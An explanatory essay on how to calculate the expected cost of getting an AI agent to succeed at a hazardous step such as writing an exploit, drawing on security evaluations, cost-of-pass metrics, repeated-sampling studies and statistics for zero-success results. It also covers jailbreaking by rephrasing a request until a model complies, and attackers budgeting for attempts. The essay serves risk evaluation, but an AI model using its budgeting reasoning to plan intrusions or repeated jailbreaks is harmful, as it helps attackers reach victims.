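# The expected cost of brute-forcing hazardous steps with AI

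## What does it mean to brute-force a hazardous step?

An AI model fails more than 98% of the time on a security challenge based on a misused cryptographic scheme. Each attempt costs $3.81, so a success costs about $224 on average. These figures come from *When Success Rates Mislead*, a December 2025 article by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

Brute-forcing a hazardous step means making up for a low chance of success with many tries. This matters for judging how dangerous a model is, because evaluators mostly report success rates, and a rate of one or two per cent looks like inability. Dividing the cost of a try by its chance of success gives the expected cost of succeeding, which depends as much on the cost of each try as on the model's skill.

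A hazardous step is a single task that must succeed for a harmful project to continue. The clearest examples come from computer intrusion. An intruder needs an exploit, which is a working method of using a vulnerability, or security flaw, in software. Writing the exploit is a hazardous step because the intrusion can't continue without it. Moving from the first compromised machine to others on the same network is another. Some hazardous steps take place outside computing, for instance in a laboratory, and each attempt at them uses materials as well as computer time.

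### What counts as an attempt

An agent makes the tries. It is an AI model that acts through tools over many turns with little or no human help. A model alone only produces text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier turns and enforces limits. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word or part of one.

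An attempt, or run, is one complete try at a step, from a fresh start to success, failure or a set limit. The limit may be a number of turns, tokens, hours or dollars. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let agents use up to 50 million tokens per run, but the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran attempts of this kind on Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to recover a hidden short string of characters, called the flag. The agents had a command line, Python and a tool for submitting answers. The harness checked up to three answers per attempt against the true flag. It stopped any attempt whose token bill exceeded a cap, $2.10 for most of the models, and counted it as a failure.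 Under that cap, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the challenges with about 21 tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% with about 145.

A verifier is any test of whether an attempt has succeeded. Comparing the answer with the flag is a simple example, which is automatic and costs almost nothing. Outside a competition, the verifier may be a physical experiment or an expert who reads the output, and checking then adds to the cost.

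Control over the model matters too. In the same experiment, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, GPT-5.6 Sol refused about nine in ten, and DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none. DeepSeek v4 Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision. A person could then repeat an attempt a thousand times without the risk of the developer closing their account. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. AISI later found a shorter gap on 70 narrow cyber tasks, where the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the strongest models released four months before it.

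"Brute force" has an older, narrower meaning in security. Someone who brute-forces a password tries the possible passwords one after another until one opens the account. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. Every wrong guess eliminates one, so the search must eventually succeed, and it takes about 5,000 guesses on average if the code was chosen at random. The guesses require no thought, and each takes the same effort.

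An agent's attempt involves many steps, such as running commands, reading error messages and changing its plan. Language models produce different output each time, so a second attempt may find a route that the first one missed. But a failed attempt doesn't eliminate an option, since the agent may make the same mistake again, and no number of attempts guarantees success. In both kinds of brute force, the attacker expects most attempts to fail and budgets for those failures in advance.

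### Why failure used to be expensive

Before AI agents, each failed attempt at something like an exploit used up hours of skilled work. Suppose a rare specialist needs a week for each try and succeeds once in fifty. One success then takes about a year of the specialist's time, and the attacker has to pay for the failed weeks too. Few criminal groups would finance that when easier targets exist.

Allodi and Massacci modelled how such costs shape attackers' behaviour. Because developing an exploit has a large upfront cost, their model predicts that mass attackers will be slow to start exploiting new vulnerabilities, will prefer those that are easy to attack, and will tend to exploit only one per version of a program. A large dataset of observed attacks supported these predictions.

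Human hours add to the cost a second time if each victim needs individual attention. Cormac Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorted attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, reaching twice as many people costs less than twice as much, and often hardly more. According to Threatpost's report on Herley's work, *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, sending ten million phishing emails instead of five million takes negligible extra time and money once the infrastructure is in place. In a non-scalable or targeted attack, reaching twice as many people costs twice as much, because somebody has to spend time on each one.

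Herley's example gives both kinds of attacker the same budget. A documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. A targeted attacker who spends one hour per victim, with that time priced at the minimum wage, reaches 386 people for the same $2,800.

Individual attention raises the success rate. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of recipients fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for emails that used personal information about them. The success rate is four and a half times higher, but the attacker reaches roughly 900,000 times fewer people. The attacker's reward is the number of people attacked, multiplied by the share who succumb and by the average value taken from each, so only a higher value per victim can make up the difference. Targeted attackers therefore need victims who are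 much richer than average and visibly so. Most people are neither, which Herley believes is a good part of why so many careless users come to no harm.

Spammers also cannot afford to pay people to personalise mass messages. Herley calculated that a mass campaign could afford less than $0.00002 extra per message for personalisation.

By the same reasoning, many attacks that look easy against a single victim are unprofitable against a large population, where they have to pay on average across everyone attacked. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of bank customers who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name may get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than those accounts would yield.

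Failures weigh heavily in that average. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, counts the gain over all attacks, including those that bring in nothing, and calls cost the main limit on what attackers do. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attacks to stay in business, the attacker must find an observable sign that is about 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everybody else. Such signs are scarce. By the same formula, an attacker who needs only one success in every 1,000 attacks can use a sign that is only ten times more common. Lowering the cost of failure therefore makes more people profitable to attack, even if the attacks themselves get no better.

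Agents do not fit neatly into either of Herley's classes. A hundred attempts cost about a hundred times as much as one, so spending grows as it does in a targeted attack. An attempt's $3.81 is also not a small sum by the standards of spam, since it is about half the hourly minimum wage in Herley's example. But the money now buys a different kind of work. It pays for a poor but real chance of breaking a cryptographic scheme, which the attacker could not get by hiring someone at minimum wage, and the attacker can buy hundreds of such chances without recruiting anybody. If one attempt produces an exploit that works on many machines, the attacker can spread the one-time cost of all the failures over every victim.

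Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, expected language models to weaken the division between mass and targeted attacks. They argued that attackers had almost always had to choose between putting great effort into one valuable target and running one generic attack against millions, because nobody could pay people to study a million targets individually. A model can do some of that work. In one of their tests, language models searched half a million emails belonging to 150 employees of the energy company Enron for sensitive information such as passwords and card numbers. The cheapest models did it for roughly $60 to $100, or well under a dollar per employee. Conventional scanning software cost $1.50 for the whole collection and found about half as many passwords. The models could also identify material suitable for blackmail, such as an executive's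 affair with a colleague.

Carlini and colleagues thought that the unreliability of language models would not hinder attackers much. They reasoned that if a tenth of the attempted exploits fail, the attacker loses a tenth of the value. This is reasonable at that failure rate, but when 98 attempts in 100 fail, the losses are no longer small, and whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how much the attacker loses with each failure.

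### Four conditions for repetition

Repeating attempts is a workable way through a hazardous step when four conditions hold.

1. Attempts are cheap, measured against the attacker's means and against what a success is worth. A sum that is trivial for a government may be out of reach for one person.
2. The attacker can recognise success. A hundred attempts may leave behind a hundred plausible exploits, and without a verifier nobody knows which of them works.
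3. Failure leaves the way open. Irregular notes that a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged, ready for the next try. It can also alert the defenders. A failure that ends the chance to try again, through detection, a repaired flaw or a blocked account, is a lockout.
4. The chance of success is above zero. No budget buys a result that the agent is incapable of producing. A run of failures is weak proof of incapacity when little money went into it, and Irregular accordingly asks evaluators to state what they spent before giving up: a task still unsolved after $10,000 in tokens is a very different finding from one abandoned after $2.

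## How is the expected cost of a success calculated?

The expected cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt (c) divided by the chance that an attempt succeeds (p). An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt works makes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected total is c/p. If each attempt costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, the expected cost of a success is $100.

### Why it takes 1/p attempts on average

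Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent, which means that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. Let m stand for the expected number of attempts. The attacker has to make the first attempt in any case. If it fails, which happens with probability 1 − p, the attacker is back at the start and can expect to need another m attempts. This gives an equation:

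m = 1 + (1 − p)m

Subtracting (1 − p)m from both sides leaves pm = 1, so m = 1/p. In Irregular's cryptographic challenge, p is 1.7%, so a success takes about 59 attempts on average.

The number of attempts needed in any particular case can be far from the average. The first success comes on attempt k if the k − 1 attempts before it all fail and attempt k succeeds, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p. The number of attempts therefore follows a geometric distribution. When p is small, its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is nearly as large as its mean. In the cryptographic challenge, the standard deviation is 58 attempts and the mean is 59.

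The geometric distribution is also memoryless, so under the assumptions an attacker who has failed 100 times can still expect to need 59 more attempts. In practice, 100 failures may be a reason to think that p is lower than the estimate, for instance because this target is harder than the ones in the test.

The formula works even when attempts differ in cost, because c is the average cost across all attempts, successful or failed. Evaluators usually just divide their total spending by the number of successes, which gives the same result because the number of attempts cancels out.

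### Cost-of-pass

Two groups separately proposed this ratio as a way to evaluate AI models. The earlier proposal came from Stanford in April 2025, when *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defined the expected cost of one correct answer from a language model. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2026 meeting. The paper draws on the economics of production, treating a language model as an unreliable producer and using the idea of a frontier, which is the lowest cost at which any available producer can make a given output.

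To estimate the cost-of-pass, an evaluator runs a model several times on one problem with the same prompt and settings. The success rate is the share of correct answers. The cost of an attempt is the average number of tokens multiplied by their price, plus any charges for outside tools. If the model can't solve the problem, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

Erol and colleagues then took the lowest cost-of-pass among all available models and a human expert as the frontier. They assumed that a qualified expert nearly always succeeds, so the expert's cost-of-pass is the wage for the time needed. For a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, they estimated 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. However poor the models are, the frontier is never higher than what the expert charges, as long as an expert is for hire.

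The formula c/p gives the expected cost of one particular step, and an average over steps of unequal difficulty can be badly wrong for most of them. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 12.5% of the time, at about two hundredths of a cent per attempt. Dividing the average cost by the average success rate suggests that a correct answer costs less than a fifth of a cent. But when Erol and colleagues calculated the cost problem by problem, with an expert at $20 as the fallback, the average was $15.33. The model failed all eight runs on roughly three quarters of the problems, so the expert had to solve them.

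The ratio also helps in judging methods that raise the success rate. A method that triples the cost of an attempt has to more than triple the chance of success to lower the expected cost. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer counts. Voting did not lower the frontier cost on any of their six datasets.

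They demonstrated a weakness in their own framework by telling Llama-3.1-8B to pick answers at random on multiple-choice questions. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs only four times as much as a guess. On GPQA Diamond, a correct answer cost $0.00021 by guessing and $8.07 with the best real model combined with the expert, but the guesses are useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answers. Random output is less of a problem for exploits, which aren't picked from four options, but c/p still leaves out the cost of finding out which attempt succeeded unless the evaluator adds it to c.

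METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, reviewed such metrics and described cost-of-pass as the expected cost under independent retries. According to METR, most evaluations fix the spending and report the score each agent reaches. Cost-of-pass instead measures the expected spending needed to reach a fixed result, which is closer to the situation of an attacker who needs one particular thing to work.

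### Irregular's proposal

Irregular, working in computer security, arrived at the same ratio eight months after Erol and colleagues and named it Expected Cost per Success. Irregular argues that a model that fails a test 99 times out of 100 may have the skill but show it inconsistently, whereas a student with the same record lacks it. If the model does have the skill, the remaining barrier is the cost of trying again.

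Success rates can also fail to reflect a change in danger. Irregular gives the example of a new model that is no more skilled than the old one but a hundred times cheaper to run. An attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, but the success rate is the same.

Irregular calculated the expected cost of a success for two of its challenges. In the cryptographic challenge, an attempt cost $3.81 and succeeded 1.7% of the time, so the expected cost was $3.81 divided by 1.7%, or $224. The network challenge combines lateral movement (getting from one machine to others on the same network) with exploiting a publicly known vulnerability. An attempt cost $40.18 and succeeded 4.16% of the time, for an expected cost of $965. Part of the difference in cost comes from the limit on each run, which was 100 turns in the cryptographic challenge and 1,000 in the network challenge.

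The network challenge has a higher expected cost per success, even though the model solved it more than twice as often, because each attempt costs over ten times as much.

Irregular concludes that challenges like these should count as practically solved. That is reasonable for the attacker it has in mind, a non-state group that goes after many systems, needs only an occasional success and can spend $100 or even $1,000. The conclusion doesn't apply to an intruder who will get only three tries at one guarded network before somebody notices. At 4.16% per attempt, three tries give a 12% chance of success, and a larger budget doesn't raise that chance.

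The dollar figures are also less exact than they look. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind them, and a rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 runs or from four in 96. A standard 95% confidence interval for the expected cost would run from about $190 to $38,000 in the first case and from about $390 to $3,500 in the second. AISI similarly cautioned that the samples in its tests with Irregular were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. A cost per success based on a handful of successes can distinguish hundreds of dollars from hundreds of thousands, but not much finer differences.

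Developers and evaluators have begun to report the cost per success. OpenAI's updated system card for GPT-5.2, the document describing the model's tests and risks, gave an average cost per success on Irregular's challenges. In 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.5 solved more multi-stage attack scenarios than GPT-5.4, at a lower cost per success. Irregular's later *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found GPT-5.6 Sol slightly more capable than GPT-5.5, at a similar or slightly higher cost per success. Neither assessment gives the amounts in dollars, so a reader can't tell which attackers could afford them.

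Some researchers report the inverse ratio, successes per $1,000. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes a harness that runs several open-weight agents in parallel, and tests it on 869 cases from ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit writing. With the open-weight model GLM-5.3, the harness produced 157 exploits at an average of $20.91 per case, or 8.64 exploits per $1,000. GPT-5.5 produced 129 at $35.43 per case, or 4.19 per $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by these yields gives the cost per success, about $116 for GLM-5.3 and $239 for GPT-5.5. These are averages over the whole benchmark, so, as with the mathematics questions, an exploit for one chosen vulnerability may cost much less or much more.

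### How much money gives a good chance?

An attacker who sets aside exactly c/p may well end up with nothing. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the cryptographic challenge, a success takes 59 attempts on average, but 59 attempts give only a 64% chance of at least one success. More than a third of attackers who stopped after that many attempts would have failed every time.

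The formula also works in reverse. To reach a chosen chance of success q, the attacker needs n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying by the average cost of an attempt gives the budget. These are the results for Irregular's two challenges:

| Chance of at least one success | Cryptographic challenge | Network challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 attempts, $156 | 17 attempts, $683 |
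| 90% | 135 attempts, $514 | 55 attempts, $2,210 |
| 95% | 175 attempts, $667 | 71 attempts, $2,853 |
| 99% | 269 attempts, $1,025 | 109 attempts, $4,380 |

An even chance of success costs less than the expected $224 because a few very unlucky attackers, who need hundreds of attempts, raise the average. When p is small, the budget is about 0.7 times c/p for an even chance, 2.3 times for 90%, 3 times for 95% and 4.6 times for 99%. If the assumptions hold, going from an even chance to 99% therefore multiplies the budget by only between six and seven.

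The budgets are amounts to have available, and most attackers would spend less because they stop at the first success. An attacker who reserves $514 for the cryptographic challenge will spend about $202 on average, with a one-in-ten chance of spending the full $514 without succeeding.

The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A group that repeats the exercise many times will pay close to c/p per success, because good and bad luck average out. For someone with one project and fixed savings, the budget needed for a 90% or 95% chance of success is more relevant. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that two strategies with the same expected cost can carry very different risks, and suggest adding a measure of the spread or replacing the average with a median or a worst case.

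### Why a successful run is cheap

Irregular also published the average cost of the successful runs alone, which was $2.87 in the cryptographic challenge and $7.15 in the network challenge. Both are lower than the average for all runs because a successful run ends when the model reaches the goal, while a failed run usually continues until it hits the limit.

The price of a success is much higher than the $7.15 spent on the successful run, because nobody knows in advance which runs will succeed and the attacker has to pay for the failures too. At a 4.16% success rate, there are about 23 failures for each success. Based on Irregular's averages, a failed run in the network challenge cost about $41.60, so the failures cost roughly $959. Adding $7.15 for the successful run brings the total back to about $965. The successful run accounts for less than 1% of that total, and for slightly more than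 1% in the cryptographic challenge.

The expected cost of a success is the mean cost per trial divided by the success rate. The mean cost per trial is easy to confuse with the average cost of successful trials because some reports print them next to each other. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave both figures for a test called CyberGym.

Successful runs cost little, which may mean that most successes come early. If so, stopping hopeless runs sooner would make each attempt cheaper for the attacker, though too short a limit would also cut off runs that would have succeeded.

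### What if no attempt has succeeded?

When a model has no successes, the calculation would divide by zero, so Erol and colleagues set the cost-of-pass to infinity. This is right if the model really can't do the task. But they ran each model only eight times per problem, and a model with a 31% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all eight about one time in twenty. An infinite cost-of-pass may therefore only reflect the small sample.

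Medicine has a standard method for this problem, because doctors often have to judge the risk of a complication they haven't seen yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote for surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. Drug-safety specialists call it the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

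The rule follows from the same formula as the budgets. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. If p were higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After 100 failures, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

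If p is at most 3/n, then the expected cost per success, c/p, is at least c × n/3. Since c × n is the evaluator's total spending so far, a success costs at least about a third of that on average. In Irregular's comparison of unsolved tasks, the $10,000 supports the claim that a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. The $2 supports a claim of only 67 cents, which rules out very little. To show that a success costs more than $10,000 on average, an evaluator has to spend about $30,000 without seeing one.

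No number of failures sets an upper limit on the expected cost, because p may be zero. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely capability threshold and mentions only in a footnote that one could estimate a confidence interval. The interval deserves more prominence, because whether zero successes indicate a threshold depends on how much was spent on the attempts.

The opposite error is to use 3/n in further calculations as if it were the best estimate of the success rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% upper limit, chosen out of caution, may backfire when used for predictions or decisions. An evaluator who made this error would tell policymakers that a success costs a third of the test budget, even though the failures make a cost that low unlikely. The paper recommends Bayesian statistics instead, in which the analyst combines the data with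 prior knowledge and keeps the whole range of possible values. The starting assumption then matters. After 100 failures, one conventional neutral assumption puts the average estimate of p near 1% and another puts it near 0.5%, which doubles the estimated cost. Evidence from related tasks, such as whether the model solves slightly easier versions, is a better guide than either assumption.

### What evaluators should report

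When evaluators report what they spent on an unsolved task, Irregular wants them to include the cost of giving the model tools or human help. METR's ideal measure is broader and counts everything an attempt uses, including the model's computing, a person's time, and the cost of running any experiments.

Irregular also recommends reporting token counts beside dollars, or repeating the tests regularly. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year if prices fall, and the old dollar figure would then overstate the cost of the attack. A reader with the token count can recalculate the cost at the new price.

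Irregular sees falling prices as one of four limitations of its measure. Another is that costs differ between attackers. A well-organised group that has already paid for good tools may spend less per attempt than the evaluator did, while a beginner who can't reproduce the harness will spend more. Irregular suggests leaving a safety margin for attackers with better agents. Cost is also sometimes the wrong measure, such as when a failed attempt prevents further ones. Finally, most tests lack the monitoring and active defences of a live system, which lower the chance of success and can raise the cost of each attempt. If live defences halved p and doubled c, the expected cost of $224 in the cryptographic challenge would rise to almost $900.

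## When does paying for more attempts fail to buy success?

The expected cost of a success is c/p only if every attempt has the same chance of working, checking is free, and the attacker can try again after a failure. Differences in difficulty and costly checks can each raise the expected cost to many times c/p. A lockout can prevent the attacker from succeeding no matter how much they spend.

### Any target or one given target

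Suppose an attacker faces many targets. An attempt succeeds 10% of the time on half of them and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is 5.05%, so the simple formula gives an expected cost per success of c/0.0505, or about 20c.

An attacker who will take any target, and picks a new one for every attempt, should expect to pay about 20c for a success. If the attacker instead needs one particular target and doesn't know which half it belongs to, the expected cost is 505c. An easy target takes 10 attempts on average and a hard one takes 1,000, and the mean of the two is 505.

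An attacker who takes any target pays c/E[p] on average, where E is the average over targets, while an attacker with a given target pays c × E[1/p]. By Jensen's inequality, E[1/p] is larger than 1/E[p] unless all targets are equally difficult. Hard targets barely affect the average success rate but make up most of the average cost. In the example, the hard half accounts for about 1% of the average rate and 99% of the average cost.

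If an evaluator runs every task in a benchmark equally often and divides total spending by total successes, the result is c/E[p], the cost per success for someone who doesn't mind which task the model solves. Erol and colleagues instead averaged the cost per success across problems, which gives the expected cost for someone who needs a particular answer.

Mixing easy and hard targets raises the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success even more than it raises the mean number. If every target had a 5.05% success rate per attempt, 45 attempts would give a 90% chance. On a target drawn at random from the mixed population, 45 attempts give only a 52% chance, because they succeed on nearly all the easy targets but hardly any of the hard ones. Reaching 90% takes 1,609 attempts.

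### When the average cost is infinite

Real targets do not come in just two grades of difficulty. Statisticians often describe a spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. The average success rate is α/(α + β). The average number of attempts on a given target is

E[1/p] = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1)

if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

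Two populations with the same 5% success rate can therefore differ greatly in how many attempts an attacker needs against a given target. If α is 2 and β is 38, a success takes 39 attempts on average, about twice the 20 that the simple formula gives. If α is 1 and β is 19, the average is infinite, even though every target has some chance of falling and half of them fall within 19 attempts. The share of targets that have not fallen after n attempts is 19/(19 + n), which is 1.9% after 1,000 attempts and 0.19% after 10,000. These few targets take so many attempts that the average keeps growing as the limit on attempts is raised, by about 44 for every tenfold increase.

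When the mean cost is infinite, the average cost an evaluator measures increases with the limit at which they stop. The median cost and the budget for a 90% chance of success remain finite, so they are safer to quote.

### What happened when researchers sampled thousands of times

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from the code-sharing site GitHub, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt each.

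Several attempts with one model could also cost less than a single attempt with another. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

These models are long out of date, but their results clearly show unequal difficulty. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97% of them. In fact, 250 attempts solved only 56%, so many issues must have had a success rate far below the average. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems at the first attempt and 57% within 10,000. At a uniform rate of 0.27%, it would have solved practically all of them. On competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts per problem.

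Brown and colleagues found that the share of solved problems often followed a power law in the number of attempts. This is puzzling because the chance of failing all k attempts at one problem is (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and this shrinks exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that each problem follows the exponential curve. The average doesn't, because the easy problems are solved early and the remaining ones have smaller and smaller success rates.

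They fitted the average with the curve

−log S ≈ ak⁻ᵇ

where S is the average share of problems solved within k attempts, and a and b are constants for each model and benchmark. When S is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the unsolved share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, such a curve appears if and only if the number of very hard problems follows its own power law near p = 0. For a Beta distribution, b equals α, so a b of 1 or less implies an infinite average number of attempts.

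All the reported values of b were below 1. For seven Pythia models on mathematics problems, b ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. For six commercial models on jailbreaking, in which a user repeatedly rephrases a harmful request until the model complies, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.49. Halving the unsolved share takes about 6.5 times as many attempts at b = 0.37 and more than 35 times as many at b = 0.19. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which complied with every request within the budget and so had no very hard cases to slow the average down.

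Even 10,000 attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, so the infinite average comes from extending the fitted curve to rates that nobody has observed. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that benchmark design is part of the cause, since designers deliberately include problems of widely varying difficulty. Difficulty may be distributed differently across the software an attacker encounters.

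Schaeffer and colleagues found that they could predict b with between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the usual computing by first estimating the distribution of success rates and then calculating the curve from it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to predict success at many more attempts than the evaluator ran. An evaluator could use it to estimate what a determined attacker would achieve without paying for all of the attacker's attempts, but the estimate depends heavily on a tail of hard tasks that the test barely sampled.

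Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that, when a fixed budget must cover many problems, it is better to move on after every failure than to keep trying one problem until it is solved. Under this rotation, unsolved problems get another attempt only after all the others have had a turn. Each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a different problem. In their illustration, trying each problem until it is solved uses up a budget of 120 attempts on the third of eight problems, which is very hard. With b at 0.3, ten times the budget solves only twice as many problems under that policy, but ten times as many under rotation, as long as fresh problems remain.

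This result favours the attacker who will take any target, but the proof assumes that switching is free. An attacker may have to find and study each new target before the first attempt. Suppose this preparation costs the same as 20 attempts in the population with success rates of 10% and 0.1%. Moving on after every failure then costs 416c per success. The cheapest policy is to give up on a target after about 20 failed attempts, which costs about 76c per success.

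### A run of failures is evidence

An attacker with one given target can't switch to another, but can still learn from failure. The attacker is usually unsure of p, and may not know whether the model can do the step at all. If the model lacks knowledge that the step requires, every attempt will fail for the same reason.

Suppose the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the step is impossible for the model and that each attempt has a 2% chance. If the step is possible, the chance of 200 failures in a row is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.76%. If it is impossible, 200 failures are certain. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

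0.5 × 0.0176 / (0.5 × 0.0176 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.7%

as the remaining probability that the step is possible. It was still about 12% after 100 failures. The first attempt had a 1% chance of success overall, and attempt 201 has a chance of about 0.035%, so the attacker now pays the same price for a twenty-ninth of the chance.

Whether more attempts are worth paying for depends on the value of success. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) models an attacker who knows each attempt's chance of success, p, pays c for each independent attempt and gains G if at least one works. The attacker fixes the number of attempts in advance. In this model, a rational attacker makes no attempts if p is below 1 − e^(−c/G), which is roughly c/G when c is much smaller than G. If each attempt costs $1 and success is worth $1,000, the threshold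 is about 0.1%.

An attacker who is unsure of p and can stop at any time should quit when the updated chance of success, multiplied by the prize, falls below the cost of the next attempt. With the beliefs above and $1 attempts, that happens after about 146 failures for a $1,000 prize and about 262 for a $10,000 prize. A prize ten times larger justifies less than twice as many attempts because each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed.

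Changing the method can help more than repeating it. Brown and colleagues used the same prompt for every attempt and relied on the randomness in the model's output for variety. They suggest that varying the attempts in other ways, or showing the model its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, could improve the results. For an attacker who has failed 200 times with one model, switching to a different model or harness offers a new chance of success to the extent that it doesn't share the same weakness.

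### When checking costs more than trying

An attacker who has to check every attempt at a cost of v pays

(c + v)/p

per success. With $1 attempts and a 1% success rate, a success costs $100 if checking is free. If a person has to examine each result for $50, which buys half an hour at the $100 an hour that Erol and colleagues assumed for an expert, it costs $5,100. Lower model prices would hardly help, since $5,000 of the total goes on checking and would remain even if attempts were free.

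An automatic filter can spare the expert most of the work. Suppose a free test lets through every real success and also 5% of the failures. On average, a success comes with 99 failures, of which about five pass the test, so the expert examines about six results instead of 100. If f is the share of failures that pass, the cost per success is

[c + v(p + (1 − p)f)]/p

which comes to about $398. The size of the saving depends on both the quality of the filter and the success rate:

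| Method of checking | Cost per success, p = 1% | Cost per success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Free and exact | $100 | $1,000 |
| $50 expert check of every result | $5,100 | $51,000 |
| Filter with 5% false alarms, then expert | $398 | $3,548 |
| Filter with 0.5% false alarms, then expert | $175 | $1,300 |

A filter that rejects some good work does less damage, because the attacker can make up for the rejected work with more attempts. If the 5% filter also rejected a fifth of the real successes, the cost at p = 1% would rise from $398 to about $484.

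False alarms are more serious for an attacker who has no expert and must trust the filter. Of the results that pass the 5% filter, only 17% are real successes when p is 1%, and only 2% when p is 0.1%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for mathematical problems, where the more attempts it takes to get an answer that passes the test, the more likely that answer is to be wrong. Human experts rechecked accepted answers for the paper and found that the share of false ones rose with the number of attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the problem.

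When a check accepts some wrong solutions, more attempts don't make an accepted solution more likely to be right, because they produce false positives and real successes in the same proportion. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) demonstrated this ceiling with simple programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They let models try until a solution passed a basic set of tests, then ran the accepted solutions through a much more thorough set. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

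Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct solution a value of 1 and each wrong but accepted solution a penalty of between 0 and 8. Even when computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the penalty was greater than 1, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Problems that take many attempts tend to be harder, and a wrong solution to a hard problem is more likely to be accepted.

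The gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it is widest where no test exists. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer mathematics problems 100 times and then 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when they chose among the answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored them, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

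Much of computer intrusion favours the attacker because a program can check whether an attempt worked. It can test a recovered password by logging in, or check whether an exploit gave control of a machine. The formula then reduces to nearly c/p. A written plan or a design for something physical can't be tested this way.

### When a failure ends the campaign

If a bank blocks a card after three wrong guesses at its four-digit code, a thief's chance of success is 0.03%, however cheap the guesses are.

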